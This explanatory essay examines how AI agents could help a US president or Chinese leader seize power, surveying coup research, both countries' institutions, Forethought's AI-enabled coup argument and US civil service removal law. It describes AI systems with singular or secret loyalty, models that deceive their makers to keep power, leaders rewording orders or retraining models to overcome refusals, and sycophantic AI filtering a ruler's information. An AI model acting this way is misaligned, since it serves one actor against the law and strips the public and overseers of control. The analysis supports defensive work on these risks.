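# How AI could help a US president or a Chinese leader seize power, and what could stop them

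## What seizing power means in each country

In an executive seizure of power, a head of government or party leader gains control that the existing rules deny them, either suddenly or gradually. Political scientists have counted hundreds of modern cases. Leaders have always needed people to carry out their orders, and AI can now do part of that work. The United States and China build the most capable AI systems, and each puts one person in charge of a very large state. But the two leaders start from such different positions that seizing power would involve different acts in each country.

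The most important technology here is the AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own once given a goal. In November 2026 the evaluation nonprofit METR updated its measurements of these systems (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The best agents now finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). They remain weaker where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

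### Coup, self-coup, aggrandizement, personalization

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, compared fourteen earlier datasets and defined a coup narrowly as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the sitting chief executive. This excludes rumoured plots, because they are not overt. It also excludes a general bluntly advising a prime minister to resign, as happened in Thailand in 2008, because that breaks no law. The Tanzanian army's removal of Idi Amin in 1979 does not count either, because foreigners carried it out. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold that Powell and Thyne admit is somewhat arbitrary, so the Soviet officials who displaced Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed.

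Under this definition, a sitting president cannot commit a coup by expanding the office. Powell and Thyne removed 52 events from their list because the leader was the one seizing power. Those events are self-coups, or *autogolpes*, in which a leader already in office seizes power by disabling the institutions that limit the office. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo 2016) uses the term "executive coup" for cases in which a freely elected leader suspends the constitution outright. It counts five in the 1990s, beginning with Alberto Fujimori's in Peru in 1992, and only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. Asia Times compared two later examples. Tunisia's president dismissed parliament in 2021 without being stopped, while South Korea's president tried to shut the legislature with troops in December 2024 and failed. Scholars still disagree about which events count as self-coups.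 *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) drew on eight earlier datasets and accepted 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, but set aside another 90 candidates that did not fully meet its criteria.

Bermeo thinks executive coups have largely given way to a slower process she calls executive aggrandizement, in which an elected leader weakens the checks on the office one at a time through legal channels. Each change is put to a vote or decreed by an elected official, so the leader can claim a democratic mandate for all of them. In Turkey, a 2010 referendum let the president name fourteen of the seventeen Constitutional Court judges. A 2014 law then gave the justice minister direct power over appointments to the council that oversees judges, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts. In Ecuador, 82 percent of voters backed elections for a constitutional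 assembly. At President Rafael Correa's urging, the assembly sent the sitting Congress into permanent recess, which closed it as completely as a military coup would have.

Personalization is the shift of power in a one-party state from collective bodies to a single leader. In *Power Concentration*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) argue that the members of a dictator's inner circle all want the regime to survive but compete for power within it, and that personalization happens when the leader wins. In *Personalism in Dictatorships*, Escribà-Folch and Timoneda treat it as a matter of degree and track it through eight observable signs. Four concern the party and civilian office: the leader makes posts depend on personal loyalty, founds a new support party, controls appointments to the party's executive committee, or reduces that committee to a rubber stamp (or does without one). The other four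 concern armed force: the leader takes personal control of the security apparatus, promotes loyal officers, creates a new guard or paramilitary unit, or imprisons and kills officers without a fair trial.

Separate terms for these last three categories are more useful than a single one for comparing the United States with China, because the obstacles in the leader's way are so different. Some scholars would merge the categories. *Incumbent takeovers* (Baturo and Tolstrup, 2023) collects 495 events by 279 leaders between 1918 and 2019, in both democracies and autocracies, and opens with Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Xi Jinping in China. A single category has some merit because the methods recur, with leaders avoiding term limits in much the same way anywhere, and because a long takeover can change a country from one type of regime to the other.

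Not every strong leader is a usurper. Khaled el-Azm became Syria's premier in 1962 through a confidence vote, dissolved parliament and began to rule by decree. Powell and Thyne judged that those moves were constitutional, though he later tried to go beyond the constitution. Legality alone cannot settle the question, since most of what Bermeo describes was legal. It helps to ask whether the rules in force allowed the act and whether the bodies that limit the leader can still undo it afterwards. The ordinary use of strong powers passes both tests. A self-coup fails the first. Aggrandizement passes the first test at every step, but the second becomes harder to pass, until the leader holds control that the original rules denied.

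### The United States

The US Constitution divides power among people who do not owe their jobs to one another. The president heads the executive branch, commands the armed forces and must see that the laws are faithfully executed. Congress (the House of Representatives and the Senate) writes the laws and decides what the government may spend. The president can veto a bill, and Congress can override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. The House can impeach a president by simple majority, but removing the president from office requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

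Federal judges serve for life and can strike down statutes and presidential orders. But the marshals who enforce court orders work for the Justice Department, and so ultimately for the president. The fifty states have their own governors, legislatures, courts and police, and they run elections, including presidential ones.

Roughly two million civilian employees work under the president, most of them career staff who stay on from one president to the next. Since 1883 Congress has passed laws to shield much of this civil service from political hiring and firing. Supporters of the unitary executive theory, the view that the Constitution gives the president control of the whole executive branch, consider many of these protections invalid. *U.S. Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective* (Carrier and Carothers, 2025) describes the second Trump administration as acting on that theory,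 for instance when it dismissed seventeen inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies.

US voters elect the whole House and about a third of the Senate every two years and a president every four, and nobody may be elected president more than twice. Congress sets election day by statute, so a president cannot move it by order. Cancelling an election would not extend the president's term, which ends at noon on 20 January under the Twentieth Amendment.

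To break this arrangement in a day, a leader would have to beat all of these bodies at once. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Aggrandizement is the more familiar danger. Carrier and Carothers compared the first seven months of the second Trump presidency with seven other countries, including Hungary, India and Turkey. They concluded that the United States was moving faster than most of them but had so far suffered less damage, without the deep changes to institutions seen in many of the other cases.

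### China

In China the Communist Party stands above the state. Its leading role had long appeared in the preamble of the state constitution, and a 2018 amendment added it to Article 1, as Lawrence (2018) explains in *China's Communist Party Absorbs More of the State*, a briefing for the US Congress. The Party has its own charter, hierarchy and discipline body.

On paper, the Party's lower bodies elect its higher ones. A national congress meets every five years and elects a Central Committee of about two hundred full members. The Central Committee then elects the Politburo of about two dozen people, the seven-member Standing Committee drawn from it, and the General Secretary, who leads the Party. In practice, the people at the top decide who will get these posts before anyone votes.

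The Party's leaders also run the state. In 2018, Lawrence notes, the Party's second-ranking official was premier, the head of the cabinet (the State Council), and its third-ranking official chaired the legislature, the National People's Congress. The legislature's chairman is thus a junior colleague of the General Secretary, whereas an American president faces a Congress whose leaders are elected by their own voters. The legislature's nearly three thousand delegates formally elect the state president, and in March 2018 they re-elected Xi, the only candidate, by 2,970 votes to none. Courts answer to the legislature and to the Party, and no judge can order the General Secretary to do anything.

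The army also belongs to the Party, which commands the armed forces through the Central Military Commission. The commission's chairman personally holds final authority. Since a 2017 reform, the commission has also had sole command of the People's Armed Police, the paramilitary internal security force, which previously reported to both the commission and the State Council.

China's leader normally serves as General Secretary, chairman of the Central Military Commission and state president. Only the presidency had a constitutional term limit. Deng Xiaoping introduced it in 1982 to prevent a return to a lifelong dictatorship like Mao Zedong's, as Fox News reported in *China lawmakers abolish presidential term limits*. On 11 March 2018 the legislature removed the limit of two consecutive terms by 2,958 votes to 2, with 3 abstentions.

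This was a small legal change. The presidency is the weakest of the three posts, and the Party charter set no term limit on the other two. Defenders of the amendment argued that it merely brought the three into line. A recent custom had held leaders to about ten years. Jiang Zemin gave up the post of General Secretary in 2002 but kept the military chairmanship for two more years, and Hu Jintao handed over both in 2012. After the amendment, everyone in the system could see that Xi might not follow them. He took a third term as General Secretary in 2022 and a third as president in 2023.

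### Three test cases

Suppose a US president openly ignores a final court order, one that can't be appealed. This is an executive seizure of power, limited at first to whatever the order covered. It is not a coup, because nobody is trying to unseat the chief executive. It does not fit aggrandizement well either, because the leaders Bermeo describes work through legal channels, which this president has stopped doing. If the president then treats court orders in general as optional, the courts no longer limit the office and the seizure has become a self-coup.

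It matters that the order in that example is final, because a president who appeals, or asks a higher court to suspend an order, is using the system. Real disputes tend to fall between appeal and open defiance. Carrier and Carothers describe officials in 2025 who denied that orders were valid, read them narrowly or delayed carrying them out. They cite a July 2025 count in which the administration was accused of flouting the courts in about a third of more than 160 lawsuits with a substantive ruling. Those were accusations rather than findings, and the orders that Carrier and Carothers describe came from trial judges whose rulings were open to appeal. But delay can achieve much of what defiance achieves, and people are less likely to identify when the law stopped working.

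A president who asks Congress for broad new powers and gets them is acting lawfully, however large the grant, as long as the Constitution lets Congress make it. Taking the same powers without asking would be quite different. By August 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, had found three times that the administration broke the law by withholding money Congress had appropriated.

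Even a lawful grant of power to the president can be a step in aggrandizement, because Congress can make the grant more easily than it can reverse it. Making the grant takes only an ordinary statute, which the president will readily sign, but repealing it over a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. An expiry date in the statute mostly solves this problem. The problem is much worse if the grant also weakens elections or the courts, which are the other ways to correct the mistake.

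The last case is a Chinese leader who bypasses the Politburo. The Party charter requires committees to decide major matters collectively, so a leader who decides them alone takes control that the Party's rules deny him. The right term for this is personalization, because he had no court or parliament to disable that could have stopped him, and no mandate from voters to exceed.

One hurried decision made without the Politburo in a crisis would prove little. But a Politburo that only ever hears about decisions afterwards is the rubber stamp that Escribà-Folch and Timoneda list among their signs. Outsiders have trouble telling these cases apart because the Politburo meets in private. A leader may also bypass the Politburo through formal procedures. In 2018 the Party turned four of its coordinating groups, including those for foreign affairs and cybersecurity, into full commissions, each headed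 by Xi. Lawrence reads much of that reorganisation as a transfer of power from the State Council to the Party. Whether it also moved power from the Politburo to Xi depends on who makes the decisions inside the commissions, which can't be determined from an organisation chart.

### What a dominant leader can still gain

China's leader can still gain power even if he already stands above the courts and the legislature. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* defines power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. By that definition, a leader can gain power without any change in legal rank or title, whenever someone who could have resisted him no longer can.

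The first check on a Chinese leader is his party colleagues. The Central Committee elects the General Secretary and could formally elect another. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda report that scholars see the threat of removal by other elites as the main deterrent to a dictator accumulating power, and that the threat works only while those elites can act together. A leader facing a divided elite can bargain with its members one by one and win their support for little in return. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, count Xi among the rulers who have systematically removed institutional checks. They add that China's autocracy was initially more institutionalized than Russia's, so there were more checks to remove.

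A leader has to gain control of the army separately. A chairman may have the legal right to command it and still depend on generals who have their own followings and control what he hears from the ranks. In the data that Escribà-Folch and Timoneda use, which cover dictatorships up to 2010, new dictators on average concentrate more on gaining personal control of the armed forces than of the party and civilian institutions. That average covers many kinds of regime, including several that began with military coups, and it applies only loosely to a large, disciplined party like China's.

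A ruler whom no court can stop may still lack full control over society, because local officials can hide bad news and citizens can quietly evade his policies. Gaining control over other leaders can even make this worse. Blattman and colleagues describe a "dictator's dilemma", in which subordinates who fear punishment censor themselves and deprive the ruler of information he needs, and suggest that the problem worsens when he decides alone or in a small group. This may partly explain why the economies of personalist autocracies grew by an average of 1.37 percent a year between 1961 and 2010, compared with 2.31 percent for institutionalized ones, although lower investment and more frequent conflict could account for much of the gap. A Chinese leader can therefore firmly control his colleagues and still know little about what is happening in a distant county.

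## The argument that AI removes a ruler's need for cooperation

A leader who wants more power than the rules allow needs other people to help, or at least to stand aside. Someone has to draft the order, pass it on, freeze the bank accounts and guard the door of the closed parliament, and any of them may balk. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest version of an argument that AI could remove this obstacle. Forethought is a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI. The argument has five premises:

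1. Rulers depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order, delay it or leak it.
2. AI agents can do the work of those soldiers and officials.
3. The agents will obey whoever heads the institution that runs them.
4. A leader who wants to seize power can get control of the agents.
5. The remaining checks cannot act in time.

If all five hold, a leader could seize power with very little human help. Each can also hold in part. For example, a leader could keep people in most state posts and automate only those whose holders might stop the plan.

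### Why rulers need cooperation

In October 1973 President Richard Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The next official in line carried out the order, but the two refusals turned the dismissal into a national scandal, and Nixon left office the following August. Forethought cites the episode as a case of officials checking a leader. Even when a refusal doesn't stop an order, it often alerts other people to what the leader is doing.

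A sceptic could argue that machines would add little, because plenty of officials have carried out terrible orders and some coups needed hardly anybody. Forethought itself notes that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. But those ten soldiers still needed the rest of the army to cooperate by doing nothing.

In *Seizing Power*, Singh explains how a small force can get the cooperation it needs. He drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. According to a review in War on the Rocks, he treats a coup as a coordination game, where each person's best move depends on what the others do, rather than as a battle that the stronger side wins or an election that the more popular side wins. Officers do not want to fight their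 own army or end up on the losing side, so they do what they expect other officers to do. Anyone who moves against the government will be arrested if officers all expect it to survive, but resistance becomes the dangerous choice once they all expect the plotters to win.

The plotters therefore try to change what officers expect. Australian Outlook describes how they bluff senior commanders into believing that most of the army has already defected, which Singh calls "making a fact". Seizing a radio station helps them do this. Davidson retells another trick in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview. The plotters call the top commanders together and announce that everyone present supports the coup. When nobody objects, each commander concludes that the others really do support it.

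Singh studied soldiers who overthrow governments, and much of his detail comes from Ghana. But a sitting president who orders troops to close the legislature faces a similar problem, because each officer will wonder whether the others will comply. Davidson thinks American officers are strongly attached to the Constitution and expect the same of one another, so it would be very hard to start such an operation with human troops.

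Suppose an army has a hundred units, and each commander will join a president's illegal operation only if he expects at least thirty other units to join. There are two stable outcomes. If every commander expects no units to join, none do, and if every commander expects all of them to join, they all do. Now suppose machines that always obey the president replace thirty of the units, and every commander knows this. Each of the seventy human commanders can count on thirty other units, so the only stable outcome is that they all join. With twenty machine units, the president still has to persuade the commanders that ten human units will join, instead of the thirty he would need without machines.

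Machines that reliably refused illegal orders would have the opposite effect. Seventy of them would make the operation impossible, because each of the thirty human commanders would need thirty other units to take part and only twenty-nine would be left. Refusal protects a legislature only if enough other units also refuse, or if somebody resists. Davidson suggests that a leader might need the loyalty of only about 10 percent of an automated force if the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

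### Which work AI can take over

Davidson and his co-authors assumed AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber attack. They thought companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030. In April 2025, they considered such AI far beyond existing systems. The gap has since narrowed, mostly for work whose results people can check.

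Much government work can be checked, such as matching records, reviewing files, drafting notices and deciding which case to open next. AI that takes over this work may later take over supervising it. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, defines powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* as able to do anything a person could do while working remotely, including giving directions to other people. Such a system could replace managers as well as clerks.

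Force is harder to automate than paperwork. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance but that they still rely on enforcers, who can shirk, defect or disobey. An AI agent may identify a dissident in seconds, but somebody still has to make the arrest. Forethought expects robots to take over much of this work eventually. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, and that mass production could bring this below $1. But a cheap robot is no use to a ruler if it can't clear a hostile crowd, and Forethought accepts that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task.

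Davidson told AXRP that a real automated military would have hundreds of different AI systems running hundreds of kinds of equipment, and that picturing one robot in place of each soldier is a simplification. He described this variety as an obstacle for a company trying to control the military secretly. A president giving orders openly would have less trouble, but would still have to make all of those systems follow one person's orders.

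The better reply to Lian is that a leader can gain a lot without replacing the person who carries out the final order. If agents choose the targets, write the orders and schedule the arrests, a police officer may see one name on a screen without knowing that four thousand other orders went out that morning. The officer can still refuse, but has less reason to. For now, it is much more plausible that agents can do office work than that they can do the work of police and soldiers, which makes gradual seizures of power easier to automate than sudden ones.

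A ruler also needs cooperation to stay in power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually gave way to a more democratic one because so much of society was unhappy with its rule. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI would weaken that check too, because a ruler could replace the people who had stopped cooperating. This would require automating much of the economy, a far bigger job than automating a ministry.

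### Whom the agents would obey

Forethought uses the term singular loyalty for an AI workforce that obeys one leader rather than the law or the institution it works for. AI is not inherently loyal in this way, and Forethought expects pressure against such loyalty, especially in the armed forces, where lawyers and officers will want systems to follow the law. The objection to assuming singular loyalty is that developers can train AI to refuse illegal orders, and a well-trained agent might refuse more reliably than a frightened official.

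Forethought gives several reasons why military AI may not refuse illegal orders. Leaders benefit from obedient systems even if they have no plan to seize power, and they have real authority to ask for them; a US president, for example, is the lawful commander-in-chief. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the military rushes to deploy robots during a confrontation with a rival power. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. Davidson thinks a president could defend an obedient robot army as a continuation of existing practice, since drones have never had to check whether an order was legal. He believes such an army would violate the intention of the US Constitution, but he is not confident that the text rules it out.

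It is also hard to say exactly what a law-abiding machine should do. In a constitutional crisis, even officials disagree about what the law requires. An AI agent usually has less information about the situation than a person in the same post would, and its operator can feed it false news. A leader with very capable AI advisers could search for the legal argument most likely to get the military's AI systems to comply, including loopholes that human officers would dismiss. People may also not want weapons that decide for themselves when to disobey. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether systems that control dangerous weapons can be allowed to disobey as people can. Current models sometimes refuse and sometimes comply when users ask for illegal help, but whoever controls their training can make them more or less likely to refuse.

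A different danger is secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve its institution but actually works for someone else. Forethought uses the term for a system that flexibly pursues its hidden master's interests in situations nobody planned for, not for a simple backdoor that triggers one fixed behaviour on a rare input. The most likely culprit is the head of an AI company who has replaced most of the staff with obedient AI. That person could order one generation of models to make the next secretly loyal, and so on, until some of the models ended up in military equipment.

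A sitting president has less need for AI that is secretly loyal to him. Davidson points out that the president can do everything openly and call it legitimate, whereas a company that hides a loyalty in its model has to worry that someone will discover it five years later by running a better test on a stored copy. Secret loyalty matters more as a threat to presidents and party leaders, who could automate their governments and find that the AI is loyal to someone else.

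An AI capable of helping a leader seize power might secretly have its own goals and keep the power for itself. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, argued that this risk should deter a company from planting secret loyalties in its models, because a model that can deceive everyone else on the company's behalf can presumably deceive the company too. Filan suggested that even a one-in-twenty chance of disaster should put off an executive with a comfortable life. Davidson replied that the company could run tests it had never trained the model to pass. He agreed that worried companies would hesitate to deploy their models in the military quickly, and that a coup would probably require quick deployment.

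This objection gives a head of state a good reason not to attempt a coup, but it deters only leaders who believe it. A leader who wrongly trusts the AI would still go ahead. The coup could succeed, and the country would lose its institutions before the leader lost control of the AI.

### An order that passes through ten people

To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose an unlawful order must pass through ten officials, each with an independent 5 percent chance of refusing or leaking it. The chance that all ten comply is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, so the order meets resistance about 40 percent of the time. If AI agents that always comply replace eight of the officials, leaving two people, the chance of resistance falls to about 10 percent.

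Most of the protection in this example comes from the number of officials in the chain, none of whom is brave. A leader who automates the middle of a bureaucracy therefore removes most of that protection without confronting anyone.

The agents may sometimes refuse as well, but copies of one model do not refuse independently, because they tend to respond in the same way to the same order and information. Suppose copies of a model with a 5 percent chance of refusing this order fill all ten posts, and they either all comply or all refuse. The chance of any resistance is then 5 percent, the same as for a single official. But the chance that all ten refuse is also 5 percent, whereas ten independent officials would all refuse only about once in ten trillion orders. A leader who relies on one model will therefore face fewer isolated refusals but a greater risk that the whole apparatus stops.

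Human officials do not act independently either. If Singh is right, they watch one another, and an open refusal by one makes it safer for the next to refuse. A refusal by an AI agent may have no such effect if nobody else sees it, and the leader could reword the order and try again, or retrain the model. If a model refused an order nine times in ten and each rewording were an independent attempt, seven attempts would give the leader a better than even chance of success. A human official who had refused that many times would probably have told a journalist, but Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that AI systems may have no good way to blow the whistle.

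Using models from different makers would restore some of the lost independence. Davidson suggests that one company's system could control a military robot while another company's system could shut it down. If each system had a 5 percent chance of refusing and they shared no flaw, at least one would refuse about 10 percent of the time, as with two people. Requiring several human officials to approve each major order would do more, provided they answered to different institutions.

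### Getting control and depending on whoever has it

A leader might not need to build any of this, because a more cautious predecessor could already have done so. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) considers an administration that adopts AI to become more efficient and accountable, and then passes to a new executive who wants to undermine it. Clear rules and detailed records normally help outsiders catch abuse, but they can also help the new executive learn exactly what the system will accept.

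Leaders could also gain what Forethought calls exclusive access, meaning that only a few people can use AI far more capable than anyone else's. A government might bring the most advanced AI development into one national project and, for security reasons, let only the president and a few senior officials use its strongest models. Davidson is less sure that this would be enough to seize power. He thinks the most obvious use of such a model would be to ask it how to get loyal systems into the army and the ministries. Loyal systems in those places could be enough without a superhuman adviser, because the plan would not be complicated.

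A leader who replaces people with AI still depends on those who build and run the systems. Engineers can refuse, leak or quietly sabotage the work. A foreign enemy might also steal the systems, which would be much harder to do with an army of people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a successful cyber attack on an automated military could let the attacker take command of it, not just disable it.

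Dependence can also arise without anyone betraying the leader. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu 2026) argues that power tends to move to whoever filters the reports and drafts the decisions, while the ruler keeps the formal right to sign them. Several of its examples come from imperial China. At the Qin court, the minister Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. Some officials agreed, some said nothing, and some called it a deer. Zhao Gao later had the last group prosecuted. After that, the emperor could still give orders but could not expect anyone to tell him the truth. Under the Tang, emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military messages past a slow civil service, and the eunuchs came to decide which reports the emperor saw first.

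Niu thinks AI systems that retrieve documents, summarise them and recommend a decision could acquire the same position. Models that learn from human approval tend to agree with their users, which would make a ruler feel well served while knowing less. The historical cases make this plausible. Niu's statistical evidence is less direct. Across many countries between 2016 and 2024, more capable and more digital states had fewer publicly recorded AI failures. That fits the idea that efficient bureaucracies hide their mistakes, but it does not measure whether leaders have lost control to AI systems.

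Depending on other people is a serious problem for the leader, but it may not help anyone else. Zhao Gao's power over the emperor did not make the Qin empire any freer. Dependence helps the public only if the people the leader relies on are willing and able to say no. A few dozen engineers could stop a system that thousands of clerks could only have slowed down, but they are also much easier to watch, pay well or replace. Forethought expects that AI will eventually be able to do their jobs too. The objection is strongest in the next few years, while governments still rely on outside companies for the best models and those companies still rely on human staff.

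### Whether anyone could stop it in time

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably argues that concentrated power does not by itself mean that the public has permanently lost control, so anyone who predicts that loss should explain why the means of correction would fail. Forethought's explanation depends on the path the leader takes.

Four of the paths are military. The armed forces might deploy AI that puts one person's orders above everything else, which is the most direct route for a head of state. They might also buy systems with a secret loyalty. A small group with far better cyber capabilities than anyone else could hack many weapons at once, disabling some and using the rest. Someone might also secretly build a new force. A private army would be impossible to hide today because raising one takes many people a long time, but that would change if AI could design weapons and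 robots could make them. Only this last path could work before the regular military automates much of its forces.

The remaining path is conventional and resembles the executive aggrandizement that Bermeo describes. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce tax, licensing or immigration rules much more thoroughly against opponents while leaving friends alone. AI agents loyal to the leader could replace officials in bodies that exist to check the leader, such as electoral commissions. Forethought also expects that governments which draw most of their revenue from AI companies would have less reason to care about citizens' prosperity, as in some states that depend on oil revenue. Each of these changes could happen in public, and opponents would have time to respond, though they might not agree on when to do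 so.

Military procurement is slow, and a slow rollout would give legislators, judges and officers time to object. Zershaaneh Qureshi raised this with Hadshar in the interview for 80,000 Hours. Hadshar agreed that procurement is often slow but pointed to the Manhattan Project, which took the United States only about four or five years when it feared that Germany would get the bomb first. She worries most about a long delay followed by a sudden rush, because an organisation that has hardly used AI will have had little practice in vetting it. She also doubts that time alone would be enough if one company's models were so far ahead that only those models could check the company's work. Her reply answers the objection for a war or an arms race, but slow procurement remains one of the better protections a democracy has in calmer conditions.

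When Filan asked why other people couldn't use their own AI to defend themselves, Davidson replied that control of the hardware and of official posts matters more than the quality of the models. An opposition party may have an excellent model, but it can't install that model in the army's drones or give it the legal authority of a government agency. The party can use AI to find evidence, prepare lawsuits and organise voters, which is valuable as long as courts and elections still work, so much depends on how early it acts.

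Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, counting seizures by AI companies as well as by the government. He called the number "very made up", and it is best read as his judgment that several uncertain steps would all have to succeed. He considers China and Russia more exposed because their leaders have already completed at least half the steps an American president would need. In China, this applies more to courts and elections than to Party colleagues and generals, who could still act together against the leader.

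## Presidential control of the US civil service

A president who wants the executive branch to follow orders exactly needs legal authority over its staff and a practical way to direct two million people. The Supreme Court greatly expanded that authority in June 2026, and AI could provide the means to direct so many people.

### Who can fire whom

Article II of the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to "a President". Supporters of the unitary executive theory argue that because one person holds all of this power, everyone else who uses it acts on the president's behalf, so the president must be able to direct and dismiss them. The Constitution has no clause on dismissal other than by impeachment, and the long dispute over the theory has mostly been about who can fire whom.

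In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court upheld President Woodrow Wilson's dismissal of Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon. Wilson had acted without the Senate's consent, which an 1876 statute required. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, reasoned that a president cannot execute the laws alone, so he must be free to choose assistants and to remove those he can no longer take responsibility for.

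Nine years later the Court made a large exception. Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection laws, although the law allowed this only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. After Humphrey died, his executor sued for his back pay. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the justices ruled unanimously against Roosevelt because they saw the commission's work as mostly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative" and so outside the president's power. Congress gave similar protection to the heads of dozens of agencies.

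The legal basis for the exception gradually weakened. *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) upheld limits on removing an independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigated senior officials. But the majority abandoned the "quasi" labels and conceded that the commission's powers were at least partly executive. Antonin Scalia dissented alone in defence of the unitary executive. His view had largely become the majority's by *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), which struck down job protection for the single director of a consumer finance agency.

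In March 2025 President Trump fired the commission's two Democratic members, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld her dismissal by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a president must be able to remove at will anyone who exercises executive power. He said this power includes writing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing on the government's behalf, and many regulators do all three.

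The president can now probably fire members of dozens of commissions at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). But in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court upheld protections for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the bank's distinct history, as the research service reads the ruling. In her *Slaughter* dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked what would happen to lower officers and civil servants who exercise some executive power, and predicted "chaos" in the courts and agencies that would have to settle the question.

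### The career staff

A president with an unlawful plan would depend mostly on career staff. Under the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, agencies can remove most of them only for a reason that promotes "the efficiency of the service", and only after giving them notice and a chance to respond. Since 2025 the Trump administration has dismissed some of these employees by citing Article II alone. In April 2026, Judge Jesse Furman explained that Congress had made no provision for such removals because "they were not a thing", as quoted by SDNY Blog.

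The administration argues that the reasoning in *Slaughter* also applies to officials well below the heads of agencies. The main obstacle to this argument is *United States v. Perkins* (1886), in which the Navy had dismissed a cadet engineer to save money. The Court held that when Congress lets a department head appoint an "inferior officer", someone with significant authority who works under a superior, it may also restrict that officer's removal. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) describes the first civil service ruling to address the question since *Slaughter*. The administration had fired Mary Comans, the chief financial officer of the federal disaster agency, who supervised about 450 people. Judge Michael Nachmanoff ruled that *Perkins* still stands and protects her.

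Furman (2026) reached a similar conclusion in October, holding in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* that Maurene Comey's dismissal violated both the 1978 act and the separation of powers. The Justice Department had fired Comey, a federal prosecutor for nearly ten years, by email in July 2025. She says it did so because of her perceived politics or because her father is James Comey, the former FBI director and a longtime opponent of Trump. The department plans to appeal, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ defends Maurene Comey's firing; Judge Furman rules it unlawful* (2026).

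Comey won, but the ruling came fifteen months after she lost her job. Furman awarded back pay only up to December 2025 because he inferred that she had taken another job by then, and the ruling does not return her to the prosecutor's office. An official fired for refusing an unlawful order could likewise win in court long after a replacement has carried it out.

Other employees may struggle to reach a judge. The 1978 act sends most disputes first to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals. Comans and Comey avoided the board because the government had relied on Article II instead of the act. The president can now fire the board's members at will. Its two remaining members have said it has no jurisdiction over Article II removals of anyone an agency can call an inferior officer, according to Baker and colleagues, who think employees no longer get an impartial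 hearing there.

The Supreme Court has not decided whether *Perkins* remains good law, but trial judges have so far protected career staff in the leading cases. In June a full federal appeals court agreed to hear a challenge to Article II firings, a step such courts reserve for their most important cases (Wagner 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). In December another judge let a dismissed immigration judge's lawsuit go ahead (Wagner 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*).

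A president can also remove protections by reclassifying jobs. Trump tried this in October 2020 with Schedule F, which Joe Biden cancelled before anyone had used it. Its successor, Schedule Policy/Career, covers career posts that shape policy. *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026) reported that the administration first spoke of about 50,000 employees, but the order Trump signed in June 2026 made just over 8,000 removable at will. A senior official told MeriTalk there were no plans to add more for now.

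That is about 0.4 percent of the civilian workforce, but the posts are very senior. Roughly 97 percent are at the top grade of the general pay scale or above, according to FEDagent's *Federal Workforce Shift Begins as 8,000 Positions Move into Schedule Policy/Career*. Defense One (2026) cautions that the administration's figures are hard to check because the order's 200-page appendix lists posts by internal codes. Baker and colleagues add that the new category includes the lawyers who draft the Merit Systems Protection Board's decisions.

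The administration has tried to influence hiring too. In September 2026 the public employees' union AFSCME (2026) announced that a court had preliminarily blocked what the union calls a "loyalty question" on federal job applications.

### A model of the president's preferences

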